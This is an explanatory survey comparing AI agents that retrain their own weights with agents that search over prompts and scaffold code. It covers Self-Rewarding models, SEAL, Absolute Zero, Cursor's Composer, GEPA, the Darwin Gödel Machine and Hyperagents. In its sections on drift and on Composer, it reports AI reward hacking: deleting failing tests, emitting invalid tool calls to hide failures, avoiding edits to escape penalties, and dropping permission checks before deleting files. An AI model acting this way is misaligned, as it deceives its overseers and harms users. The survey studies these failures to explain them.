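# Weight-level self-modification compared with search over agent scaffolds

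## Weights, scaffolds and the loops that change them

In a language-model agent, a language model (a neural network that produces text) chooses actions such as running a command or editing a file, and ordinary software carries them out. A self-improving agent also uses the record of its own work to change itself, so that it handles later tasks differently. It can change either the model's numerical parameters or the prompts, tools and code around the model. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted 108 published methods for agents that write software, 75 of them from the first three quarters of 2026. Only 14 of the 108 mainly change the model's parameters, and the other 94 change something outside it. These counts measure research activity and don't show which approach works better.

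### The parts of an agent

Take an agent that repairs bugs. A user reports that a program crashes on 29 February; the agent reads the code, writes a correction (a patch), runs the project's tests and submits the result. Five parts determine how it goes about this:

- The **weights** are the numerical parameters of the trained model, which determine its output for any given input. A saved copy of them at one moment is a **checkpoint**.
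- The prompt holds standing instructions, for example to run the tests before submitting.
- The tools let the model act: a file search, an editor, a test runner.
- The control code calls the model, passes its output to the tools and decides when to stop.
- The memory holds notes from earlier jobs, perhaps that this project keeps its tests in an unusual folder.

Everything on the list except the weights is text or code, and together these parts make up the **scaffold**, which many papers call the harness. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide the agent the same way and stress that its behaviour depends on the weights and scaffold together. The same weights can produce quite different behaviour under a different scaffold.

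### The loop

Most self-improving agents follow the same cycle.

1. The agent attempts some tasks. One complete attempt, recorded from start to finish, is a **rollout**.
2. An **evaluator** scores the attempts. It may be a test suite, a grader or a numerical reward.
3. Something proposes a change to the agent on the strength of those records.
4. The evaluator scores the changed agent.
5. The loop keeps the change or discards it, and starts again from whichever version survived.

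The chain of surviving versions is the agent's **lineage**.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) illustrate the cycle with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent finds the habit in its own records, drafts a new prompt that requires tests before submission, tries it on unseen tasks, and keeps it if it helps.

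Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give a compact formal version. They write the agent's changeable components as

θ = (M, mem, T, W)

for the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. The standing prompt has no letter of its own here, and it is simplest to count it with the workflow W. The agent works on a task and leaves a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in the rollout. It receives feedback r. An update function f then produces new components:

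θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Zhou and colleagues write the decision to keep or discard a candidate as a separate step, which shows where the evaluator affects the result. The next version is θ′ if the candidate passes and the old θ if it fails.

The two kinds of loop can be identical except for which components f changes. A **weight loop** turns (M, mem, T, W) into (M′, mem, T, W). A **scaffold search** keeps M fixed, as a **frozen model**, and changes one or more of mem, T and W. If the bug-repair agent submits an untested patch and the patch fails, a weight loop might train the model on a corrected version of the attempt, while a scaffold search might add a line to the prompt.

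In practice, though, step 3 usually differs between the two. In a scaffold search, the **proposer** is typically a language model that writes the candidate prompt or code. In a weight loop, an optimisation algorithm computes the new weights, although the model may write training data or training instructions for its own next update. Researchers call such data or instructions a **self-edit**.

The update function f can also change. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that parts of f may be among the agent's components, as when a module rewrites the rules for generating future changes. Pu and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that revise and reuse their update mechanism in this way. The bug-repair agent above would not qualify just because it has a new prompt.

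### Extra computation leaves nothing behind

An agent can also do better on a task by spending longer on it. It can draft five patches and submit the best, or read an error message and try again. A better patch changes the user's program but not the agent. Ren and colleagues separate the weights and scaffold from a temporary execution state (intermediate plans, the conversation so far, cached calculations). That state can strongly affect the next action, but the agent normally discards it when the task ends. Pu and colleagues make the same distinction for their coding agent. They treat a reminder to run tests that applies only to the current submission as a temporary adjustment, and a retained prompt as an update. Zhou and colleagues accordingly exclude systems that only refine their answers.

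There is an awkward middle case. Suppose a scaffold search adds a rule to draft five patches every time. The rule persists, so the loop really has changed the scaffold, but the gain may come entirely from the extra drafts. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) offers a way to take such a gain apart. It gives the original scaffold as much computation as the new one uses and records how far the score rises; call that T. It then disables whatever in the new scaffold looks tailored to the test tasks and records how far the score falls; call that O. If the total gain is ΔS, what remains is

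G = ΔS − O − T

G is only an upper bound on real improvement, because tailoring that nobody detects stays inside it.

### A test for where a change sits

When a loop has changed several parts of an agent, two swaps show which part is responsible for a given behaviour. The first restores the old weights under the new scaffold, and the second restores the old scaffold around the new weights. After each swap, researchers test whether the behaviour disappears.

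Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, ran all the combinations. Their agents planned multi-day trips with flight, hotel and distance tools, and a program scored each plan against fixed constraints. They first let a scaffold search improve the agent around a frozen model, then trained the model on successful rollouts from the improved agent. They did this for two small models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. These are the average scores on 72 tasks that neither the search nor the training had used:

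| Weights | Scaffold | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Old | New | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| New | Old | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| New | New | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Tian and colleagues treat differences below about 0.035 as noise, or 0.05 where they had fewer runs. For the smaller model, either swap lowers the finished agent's score by 0.08 to 0.09, so each part contributes to the gain. For the larger model, neither swap alone lowers the score, but making both lowers it to 0.32 (top row), so either part was enough to reach the higher score. Testing only the single swaps would wrongly suggest that neither part contributed, so the test needs all four combinations.

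It also needs to track a behaviour, not just a score. On the 9B model, scaffold search and training reached similar scores by fixing different faults. The search mostly stopped the agent from repeating itself and running out of steps, and left the share of complete but poor plans at about a quarter. Training cut that share from 28% to 5% on the unseen tasks, even under the old scaffold.

In a second experiment, on web-navigation tasks, scaffold search raised the 9B model's score from 0.26 to 0.34 on 117 unseen tasks. The most valuable edit showed the model the last two web pages in full instead of one. Tian and colleagues again trained the model on successful rollouts, but under the old scaffold the trained versions scored 0.22 and 0.23, no better than the untrained one. The gain still depended on the new scaffold, since training did not make up for the page that the old one left out.

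### Hard cases

Low-rank adaptation, or **LoRA**, trains a model without changing its original weights. For each chosen weight matrix, training fits two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA has the same shape as the original. The model then computes with the original plus BA. A square matrix with 4,096 numbers on a side holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two factors of width 32 together hold about 262,000. The trained factors form an **adapter**, a small set of extra weights that developers can keep in its own file. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters at once.

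Under the swap test, an adapter counts as weights, even though it looks like a plug-in, because removing it removes the behaviour whatever the prompts and tools. Developers can also add BA permanently to the original matrices instead of keeping it in a separate file. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) notes that the merged checkpoint then has exactly the same structure as the model before training.

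A **soft prompt** is a short sequence of lists of numbers that software places in front of the user's input. A model converts the words of an ordinary prompt into such lists, but training adjusts the lists in a soft prompt directly. The model itself stays frozen, and deleting the sequence removes the behaviour, so the change is stored outside the weights. A soft prompt still doesn't fit the definition of a scaffold well, because it is neither text nor code. It makes sense to group it with the scaffold when discussing where changes are stored, and to treat it separately when discussing whether people can read them.

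*Prime Agent* (2026) gives a model with fixed weights a text memory of notes, facts and reusable procedures, stored as versioned entries. Some entries belong to a single session, and others remain available to later ones. The lasting entries are plainly scaffold changes. A session entry is closer to temporary state, though it can affect a long job from start to finish.

*ENGRAM* (2026) moves memories into the weights by training on stored experience, then decides when to remove the external record. Wiping the memory removes the lesson before this training, but once the record is gone, only restoring the old weights will remove it. The lesson may be the same, but its classification has changed, so the test has to run on the agent's current state, not its history.

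In *SIA* (2026), a single component, the Feedback-Agent, edits the scaffold and starts weight updates, choosing among several training methods. On a legal benchmark, it added code to extract answers and re-rank candidates without changing the checkpoint. It can also train the model on the highest-scoring rollouts.

A bug-repair agent built this way might write itself a script that retrains the model every night on accepted patches. The script changes the scaffold, and the training changes the weights by giving the model new habits. Restoring yesterday's checkpoint removes those habits only until the script runs again, while deleting the script stops further training but leaves the habits in place. It therefore makes more sense to ask which kind of loop produces each behaviour than to ask which kind the whole system is.

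### Outside the weights does not always mean readable

Much of the interest in scaffold search comes from the fact that a person can read a prompt or a program but can't read billions of parameters. Scaffolds are usually readable in this way, and the clearest exception is soft prompts, which are made of lists of numbers instead of words. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested the obvious way of reading a soft prompt, replacing each list of numbers with the nearest word in the model's vocabulary. Using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, they trained soft prompts for five classification tasks while also pulling each prompt towards one of 62 irrelevant texts. On average the soft prompts lost under 2% of their accuracy, and for four of the five tasks the nearest words matched the irrelevant text almost completely. A soft prompt for judging film reviews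 could therefore read as instructions for another task. GPT-2 is an old model, but the effect grew stronger with model size in their experiments.

Later work has recovered part of the meaning of soft prompts. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, probed the model's internal activity as it processed a soft prompt and got task descriptions that were often accurate. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a second model to translate soft prompts into English, then used the translations as prompts. The translations kept on average 32% of the soft prompts' performance, so they are informative but miss most of what made the soft prompts work.

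Real text can be opaque too. *RLPrompt* (2022) used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward, to search for effective prompts made of ordinary vocabulary. The best prompts were usually gibberish, and some also worked on other models. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) deliberately searched for such strings and found unintelligible prompts that affect a model much as a given natural-language prompt does. A scaffold search that rewards only performance doesn't penalize prompts like these. They are rarer when the proposer writes fluent English, but that readability comes from the proposer, not from storing changes as text.

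### Drift and reward hacking

**Drift** is a change in behaviour, over one or more updates, that nobody asked for or approved. Zhou and colleagues supply a measure of change that helps to pin it down. Put the old and new versions of the agent in the same situation x and compare the probabilities with which they choose each action:

δ(x) = ½ Σ |p_new(a | x) − p_old(a | x)|

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. Suppose the old bug-repair agent, with a patch in hand, ran the tests 90% of the time and submitted at once 10% of the time, and the new one does so 60% and 40% of the time. Then δ is 0.3. An improvement that everyone wanted would also move δ, so the number cannot identify drift alone. Someone has to compare the movement with what the update was for. Shao and colleagues use a narrower word, "misevolution", for self-improvement that deviates in unintended ways and leads to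 undesirable or harmful results.

**Reward hacking** is scoring well with the evaluator by means its designers did not intend. The bug-repair agent might delete the failing test, leaving only tests that pass. It can do this in a single rollout, before any update. Drift happens only through updates and doesn't require exploiting the evaluator. After a dozen rounds, the agent may have stopped asking permission before it deletes files, although no test ever scored that habit.

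Feedback exploitation and behavioural drift occur together when a loop saves the exploit. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings, and which begins to offer refunds that nobody requested. The agent is exploiting its feedback, and its behaviour has drifted because the lesson is now in its memory. A better evaluator would address the cause of the refund problem, but it would catch the deleted files only if someone had thought to measure them.

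## How a model rewrites its own weights

Loops in which a model updates its own weights differ mainly in where their training examples and scores come from. Ren and colleagues sort them by whether the training signal comes from demonstrations the model writes, its judgments of its own work, or experience from an environment. The source matters because training reinforces whatever scores well, even when the score is wrong.

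### Grading its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model both to answer instructions and to grade the answers. They started from Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of instructions and answers, plus 1,630 worked examples of grading. The resulting model, M₁, then went through two rounds of this cycle:

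1. A separate, fixed model writes new instructions in the style of the human ones.
2. The current model writes four answers to each instruction.
3. The same model grades every answer out of five, for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the software averages the grades.
4. The best and worst answers form a preference pair, unless their grades are equal.
5. A training method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

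M₁ produced 3,964 pairs for training M₂, and M₂ produced 6,942 for training M₃. GPT-4, as an outside judge, preferred M₂ to M₁ in 55.5% of comparisons and M₁ to M₂ in 11.7%. M₃ beat M₂ by a similar margin. The researchers also compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and later versions again did better. The model's grading improved slightly, with its agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7% for M₁ to 81.7% for M₃. The worked examples of grading had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7% before any self-training.

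Average answer length more than doubled between M₁ and M₃, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers tend to get better grades. The method did little to improve mathematics and logic. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the score fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The researchers ran only three versions of the model and did not establish whether the loop was prone to reward hacking.

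Later researchers tried to improve the judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) points out that the original loop trains the model to grade only at the start. It adds a step in which the model compares its own judgements and trains on the better ones, and it also controls answer length. The model's grades then agreed more closely with those of humans and GPT-4, although a survey, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the gains slow in later rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution.

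Mathematics also makes it easy to check the judge, because each problem has one right answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on its own verdicts about GSM8K answers, without using the answer key in training. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without working through the problem. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

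The wrong answers became more convincing after training. Zhou tested this with the original judge, because the judge's weights were also changing and it might have become more lenient. On a smaller sample, the original judge accepted 89% of the new wrong answers, compared with 65% of those from before training. Requiring three judges from different model families to agree didn't solve the problem, as they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

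A short calculation shows when a loop is most exposed to this. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f of all answers, so it overstates accuracy by

gap = (1 − a)f − am

Because f can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. At 20% accuracy, the gap can be at most 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason step by step, it solved about 84% of a related set of problems, which limited the gap to 16 points, and the measured gap was 9. Self-grading can therefore mislead most on tasks that the model usually gets wrong, which are also the tasks where improvement would be most useful.

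The judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one given, against 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. This method works only if the judge can solve the problem itself and the two answers are easy to compare. The fault also occurs without weight training. When Zhou had a judge pick one of 16 candidate programs on programming tasks, the gap grew from 20 to 59 points.

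Accuracy stayed flat in Zhou's experiment, but it can also fall. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewards a model according to an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's output. When training continued long after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model's outputs appeared to exploit the evaluator's tendency to agree. Including the true answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

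Judges can also cause trouble by rejecting correct answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes judges that doubted a certain kind of correct answer. Models trained on their verdicts refused to give such answers even when they had the knowledge to do so, and using a jury of judges didn't remove the problem. Rewarding a model for agreement among its own answers avoided the problem and worked as well as rewarding it for matching an answer key.

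### Writing its own training text

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which the model writes training material, called self-edits, instead of doing the grading. An inner loop trains the model on a self-edit and tests the result. An outer loop trains the model to write self-edits that lead to good test results.

Suppose the model is to learn this invented passage: "The lighthouse opened in 1874. Its keeper lit an oil lamp every night until 1931, when the town installed electric light." Unlike an agent that keeps the passage in its notes, the model will have to answer questions without seeing the text again. One cycle runs as follows:

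1. The model reads the passage and a request to list its implications. It writes five different lists, and each list is a self-edit. One might include "The lighthouse used oil for 57 years."
2. For each list, the software trains a temporary adapter on the passage and the implications.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage, such as "When did the lighthouse get electric light?", without access to the text. Another model, GPT-4.1, marks the answers against a reference.
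4. The software repeats the training and test three times for each list and averages the scores.
5. It keeps the best of the five lists and discards the temporary adapters.

The outer loop does this for 50 passages, then trains the original model to produce the 50 winning lists when it sees the corresponding requests. In symbols, with S for a self-edit, the inner loop computes

M′ = FineTune(M, S)

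and tests M′. The outer update starts again from M, not from M′. The model that comes out of it is better at writing study notes, but it hasn't kept what the trial adapters learned about the lighthouse. To store those facts, someone has to run the inner update again and keep the result.

The outer loop is a simple form of reinforcement learning. Unsuccessful self-edits receive a reward of zero and drop out of the calculation, so the loop amounts to ordinary training on the successful ones. Zweiger and colleagues also tried two more elaborate algorithms but found them unstable.

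They tested SEAL with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 200 unseen passages from the question-answering dataset SQuAD. There were 974 questions, and the model never saw the passage when answering. These are the percentages it got right:

| Training text | One passage at a time | All 200 together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and implications, before outer training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
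| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and implications, after two outer rounds | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The headline improvement is from 33.5% with training on the passage alone to 47.0% with the full system. Adding implications without the outer loop accounts for 6.2 points of that gain, and the outer loop adds the other 7.3. When a single model has to learn all 200 passages together, the outer loop adds only 2.8 points.

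Rewording the prompt could help as much as the outer loop. When Zweiger and colleagues asked for a "long list" of implications, the model scored 49.3% with no outer-loop training. Asking it to rewrite the passage in several ways gave 49.4%, and two rounds of outer-loop training then raised that to 55.6%. The best result therefore depended on a good prompt, which is part of the scaffold, as well as on trained weights.

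With SEAL, a model can also choose how to train. In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters worked on visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. In its self-edits, the model chose ways to vary the example puzzles, such as rotating them, and set the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of passes through the data. After outer training, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. The test covered only eight puzzles, which the researchers had chosen because a well-configured update could solve them, and settings chosen by hand solved all eight.

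The single-passage scores don't measure what happens when updates accumulate, because every passage starts from the same model. Zweiger and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which the model updated itself on eight passages in sequence, and after each update they retested it on the earlier ones. Its accuracy on those passages gradually declined, though it never collapsed completely. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning during new training **catastrophic forgetting**. An update on an eighth passage can make the model forget the date of the lighthouse's electric light, even if the new self-edit doesn't mention lighthouses. SEAL had no mechanism to prevent this, and Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising such losses in the reward. Their test measured recall of facts, so it doesn't establish whether habits, such as asking permission before deleting files, fade in the same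 way.

SEAL is slow. Each trial of a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, and one outer round takes about six hours on two high-end processors. It also needs questions and reference answers for every passage it trains on, and the questions determine what counts as a good self-edit. If a self-edit wrongly claims that the last keeper left in 1931, and no question asks about the keeper, the error does not lower its score. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model could write the questions itself while the passage is still in its context. This would remove the need for outside questions, but it would also remove the outside check on the self-edits.

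In the original SEAL, people write the request for self-edits. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model write that request and the training settings as well. They tested Qwen3-8B in one version where only the weights retained lessons from earlier rounds, and in another where the model also saw an archive of the best and worst strategies so far.

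Without the archive, accuracy on 200 unseen passages stayed between 26% and 29%. With it, accuracy began at 4.4%, peaked at 45.1% after two rounds and then fell to 36.5%. Letting the model choose its own strategy beat a weak human-written request, but not the best one, which asked the model to rewrite the passage. That request scored 50.3% before any outer training, then also declined, to 40.7% after four rounds.

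The search also narrowed quickly. By the last round, the five strategies that the model proposed with the archive had almost identical wording and the same settings. Most of them paraphrased the passage and then listed implications, much like the human examples that Cheong and colleagues had put in the archive at the start. Cheong and colleagues suspect that repeated training on such similar material caused the later decline. Their results don't contradict the original SEAL figures, because they changed several things at once, including leaving the passage itself out of the training text and using a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning.

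### Setting its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (2025) does without supplied questions by choosing a field in which a computer can check the answers. One model both invents programming problems and solves them. Take a short program that reverses a word and removes its vowels, so that "planet" becomes "tnlp". It can give rise to three kinds of problem:

- Deduction: given the program and "planet", predict the output.
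- Abduction: given the program and "tnlp", find an input that produces it. "Planet" is one answer and "plnt" is another.
- Induction: given several inputs and outputs and a description, write the program.

The model starts with a small collection of problems of each kind. In each round, it sees some earlier examples and proposes a new program and input. The software runs the program to check that it is valid code, is safe to run and gives the same output every time. If the program passes, the problem joins the collection with that output as its answer key. For induction, the model takes a program already in the collection and writes new inputs and a description for it. The model then tries to solve the problems, and training updates the same weights for both proposing and solving.

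The solver earns a reward for correct answers. The reward for setting a problem is 0 if no attempt solves it and 1 − s otherwise, where s is the share of attempts that solve it. This reward is also 0 if every attempt succeeds, so the loop favours problems that are hard but sometimes solved.

Running the code closes the loophole that Zhou found, since a persuasive wrong answer still fails. However, it doesn't show which problems are worth learning from, so a useless puzzle gets the same reward as a useful one that is equally hard. The approach is also difficult to extend to text like the lighthouse passage, where no program can establish whether an implication is true.

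### Retraining a product from its users

Cursor repeatedly retrains Composer, the model behind the coding agent in its commercial code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process; a course by Daily Dose of DS dates the account to March 2026. The editor records how users respond to the current version of the model, and Cursor's software converts billions of tokens (word fragments) of these interactions into rewards. Training then adjusts all the model's weights. If the new checkpoint shows no significant regressions on a set of tests, Cursor releases it and starts again. Each cycle takes about five hours.

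SEAL partly chooses its own training method, but Composer doesn't. Cursor's engineers design the reward, and the model supplies the behaviour that users react to. Cursor reports that, in live comparisons, the retrained model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking. In one, the training pipeline originally threw away any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes.

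The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and the model could not be penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking a question is often right, so a single conversation might not have looked suspicious. Cursor's engineers noticed because they were tracking how often the model edited code and saw the rate dropping steeply. They then changed the reward.

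Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is harder to get away with in a live product, because real users complain when the agent fails them. That holds only if the complaints affect the reward. In the broken-call case, the pipeline discarded the examples that would have counted against the model.

A fall in activity can also be an improvement. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain) describes an earlier loop for Tab, Cursor's model for suggesting code as the user types. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor wanted Tab to make fewer suggestions, but a similar fall in Composer's activity meant that the model was avoiding work.

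### What remains after a cycle

All four designs produce a good deal of material that a developer can save and inspect:

| Loop | Training data | Scores | Versions of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | Instructions, answers and preference pairs | Grades with short written reasons | M₁, M₂ and M₃ |
| SEAL | Self-edits | Accuracy on questions about each passage | Trial adapters and a model for each outer round |
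| Absolute Zero | Programs, inputs and outputs | Results of running the code | Successive checkpoints |
| Composer | User interactions | Rewards based on users' responses | A checkpoint as often as every five hours |

None of this describes what the update changed. A preference pair records that one answer beat another, but training may strengthen any feature the winners tend to share. Yuan and colleagues never asked for longer answers, but found by measuring the output that they had become longer. Composer's clarifying questions were a similar case, noticed in a chart of its behaviour. With SEAL, the researchers discovered the loss of earlier facts only when they went back and asked about them.

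Scores can mislead even when the record is complete. In Zhou's loop, the logged share of accepted answers rose from 72% to 94%, and only a check against the hidden answer key showed that accuracy hadn't changed.

Sometimes, though, the record is enough to explain a failure. Cheong and colleagues traced the 4.4% score at the start of their archive run to a learning rate that the model had set too high. The setting was in plain text in the strategy the model had written.

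## How agents search over scaffolds and prompts

Weight training often reduces a failed attempt to a low score, whereas the proposer in a scaffold search can read the error message and add an instruction to address it. GEPA applies this idea to prompts, and the Darwin Gödel Machine applies it to an agent's whole program.

### GEPA rewrites prompts

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, tried the method on several systems, including one that answers questions by searching Wikipedia in stages. After the first search, a prompt asks the model for a second query. That prompt began as a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA improves it as follows:

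1. It divides the training tasks into a learning set and a selection set, and scores the starting version on every selection task.
2. It picks a version from the pool, which at first holds only the original.
3. It runs that version on three learning tasks and collects the rollouts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a list of documents that the search missed.
4. A model reads this material alongside the current prompt and writes a new prompt.
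5. The new version attempts the same three tasks. If its average score doesn't rise, GEPA discards it. Otherwise GEPA scores it on all the selection tasks and adds it to the pool.
6. When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average on the selection tasks.

If a system has several prompts, GEPA works on them in rotation.

The finished prompt for the second query was many times longer than the original. It instructs the model to look for what the first search missed instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. The prompt names one such region, Madeira, in a sample query. GEPA encourages this detail by always instructing the proposer to include any specialised facts that the model might not have next time, so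 a prompt can store knowledge as well as advice.

The choice in step 2 decides which lineages continue. Suppose version A solves selection tasks 1, 2 and 3, version B solves only task 2, and version C solves only task 4. A has the best average, but only C solves task 4, so GEPA keeps both as possible parents. It passes over B because A does at least as well on every task. It then picks A three times in four and C one time in four, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each leads. With this rule, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score across four benchmarks by 12.4 points, compared with about 6 when it always picked the version with the best average.

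### The comparison with weight training

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that changes the weights. Under GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more probable. Each training step here used 12 attempts at each of four tasks, so 500 steps took 24,000 rollouts. Both methods started from the same systems built around Qwen3 8B, with these test scores out of 100:

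| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | GEPA | Rollouts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
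| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45 | 49 | 55 | 3,936 |

In the ICLR version of their paper, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) report that GEPA beat GRPO by 6 percentage points on average and 19 at most, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The figure of 35 comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA took to find its best prompt, not those it used afterwards as it kept searching. Over complete runs, GEPA used roughly 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. IFBench is also weak evidence of efficiency, because neither method changed the score by as much as two points.

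GEPA used most of its rollouts to score candidate prompts. It needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on the tasks it learned from to reach its best results, which supports the idea that written feedback carries more information per attempt than a score.

The comparison covers one fairly small model. GRPO trained adapters instead of all the weights, although a check with full training on a version of HoVer showed a similar gap. GRPO did better on AIME, gaining nearly 11 points to GEPA's 5. That test has only 30 questions, each run five times, so it would be rash to conclude that mathematics favours weight training. The comparison is also too limited to show that prompts generally beat weight training.

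Prompt search has the practical advantage of not needing access to the weights. GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model, from 53.0 to 65.2 on the same six benchmarks, at a total cost of $86. There was no GRPO run on that model for comparison.

A prompt can also pass selection and then do badly on new tasks. One variant of GEPA combines prompts from two lineages that have improved different parts of a system. This helped GPT-4.1 Mini slightly, but it lowered Qwen3 8B's score on IFBench from a starting value of 36.9 to 28.2. The IFBench test uses kinds of instruction that don't appear in the training tasks, so the scores used for selection didn't measure performance on them.

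### The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Practical agents can't produce such proofs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with an experiment in which the agent changes its code and then attempts a set of programming tasks. They also keep an archive of earlier agents, any of which can be the parent of a new one.

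The archive starts with one simple agent, made of a frozen model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each iteration then goes through five steps:

1. The software picks a parent from the archive at random. A high benchmark score raises an agent's chances and having many working children lowers them, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
2. A fixed routine analyses the parent's code and benchmark logs, and writes a description of one feature to add.
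3. The parent treats this description as an ordinary programming task and makes the change in its own code. The result is a child agent.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. On the SWE-bench benchmark, a child that can still edit code goes on to 50 more, and the strongest attempt 200 in all.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

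GEPA rejects a change that lowers the score on its three tasks, while the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps such a change in case it proves useful later. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, the best agent's lineage included two versions that had scored below their parents.

SWE-bench asks an agent to fix problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot sets programming tasks in several languages. Over 80 iterations, the best SWE-bench score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that the search used, the starting agent solved 14.0% and the best one 38.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes to the agent in both runs and also worked on the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini worked on the Polyglot tasks.

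On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. This gain is still large, but it is about a third smaller than the gain on the search tasks, so some of the original improvement was specific to those tasks or due to lucky runs. The SWE-bench figure also comes from tasks that guided the search, so it may be somewhat inflated for the same reason.

The full system beat two controls on both benchmarks. In the first, the original agent writes every change, so improved agents never make changes themselves. This is essentially how *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) works, with a fixed agent that designs new agents and learns from their scores. The control's gains came early and then tapered off. The second control keeps no archive and builds each change on the latest working version, so one bad change can hold back everything after it.

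The accepted changes were ordinary engineering. The agent began viewing selected lines instead of whole files, and replacing specific passages instead of rewriting the file. It also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best, which improves accuracy but requires more computation. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

### Hyperagents can change how they improve

The routine in step 2 limits the Darwin Gödel Machine because it stays the same even as agents become better programmers and carry out its instructions more skilfully. This limit matters less when the benchmark also tests programming, because the skill that raises the score also helps with self-modification. But an agent that gets better at judging research papers doesn't get better at editing code as a result.

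Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, make the routine part of the program that the agent can edit. A hyperagent contains both the code that performs the task and the code that plans and writes changes, and it can rewrite either. They tested it on predicting whether conferences had accepted papers, and on designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. These are median scores from five runs, on tasks that the search had not used:

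| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Hyperagents, with the code for making changes fixed | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
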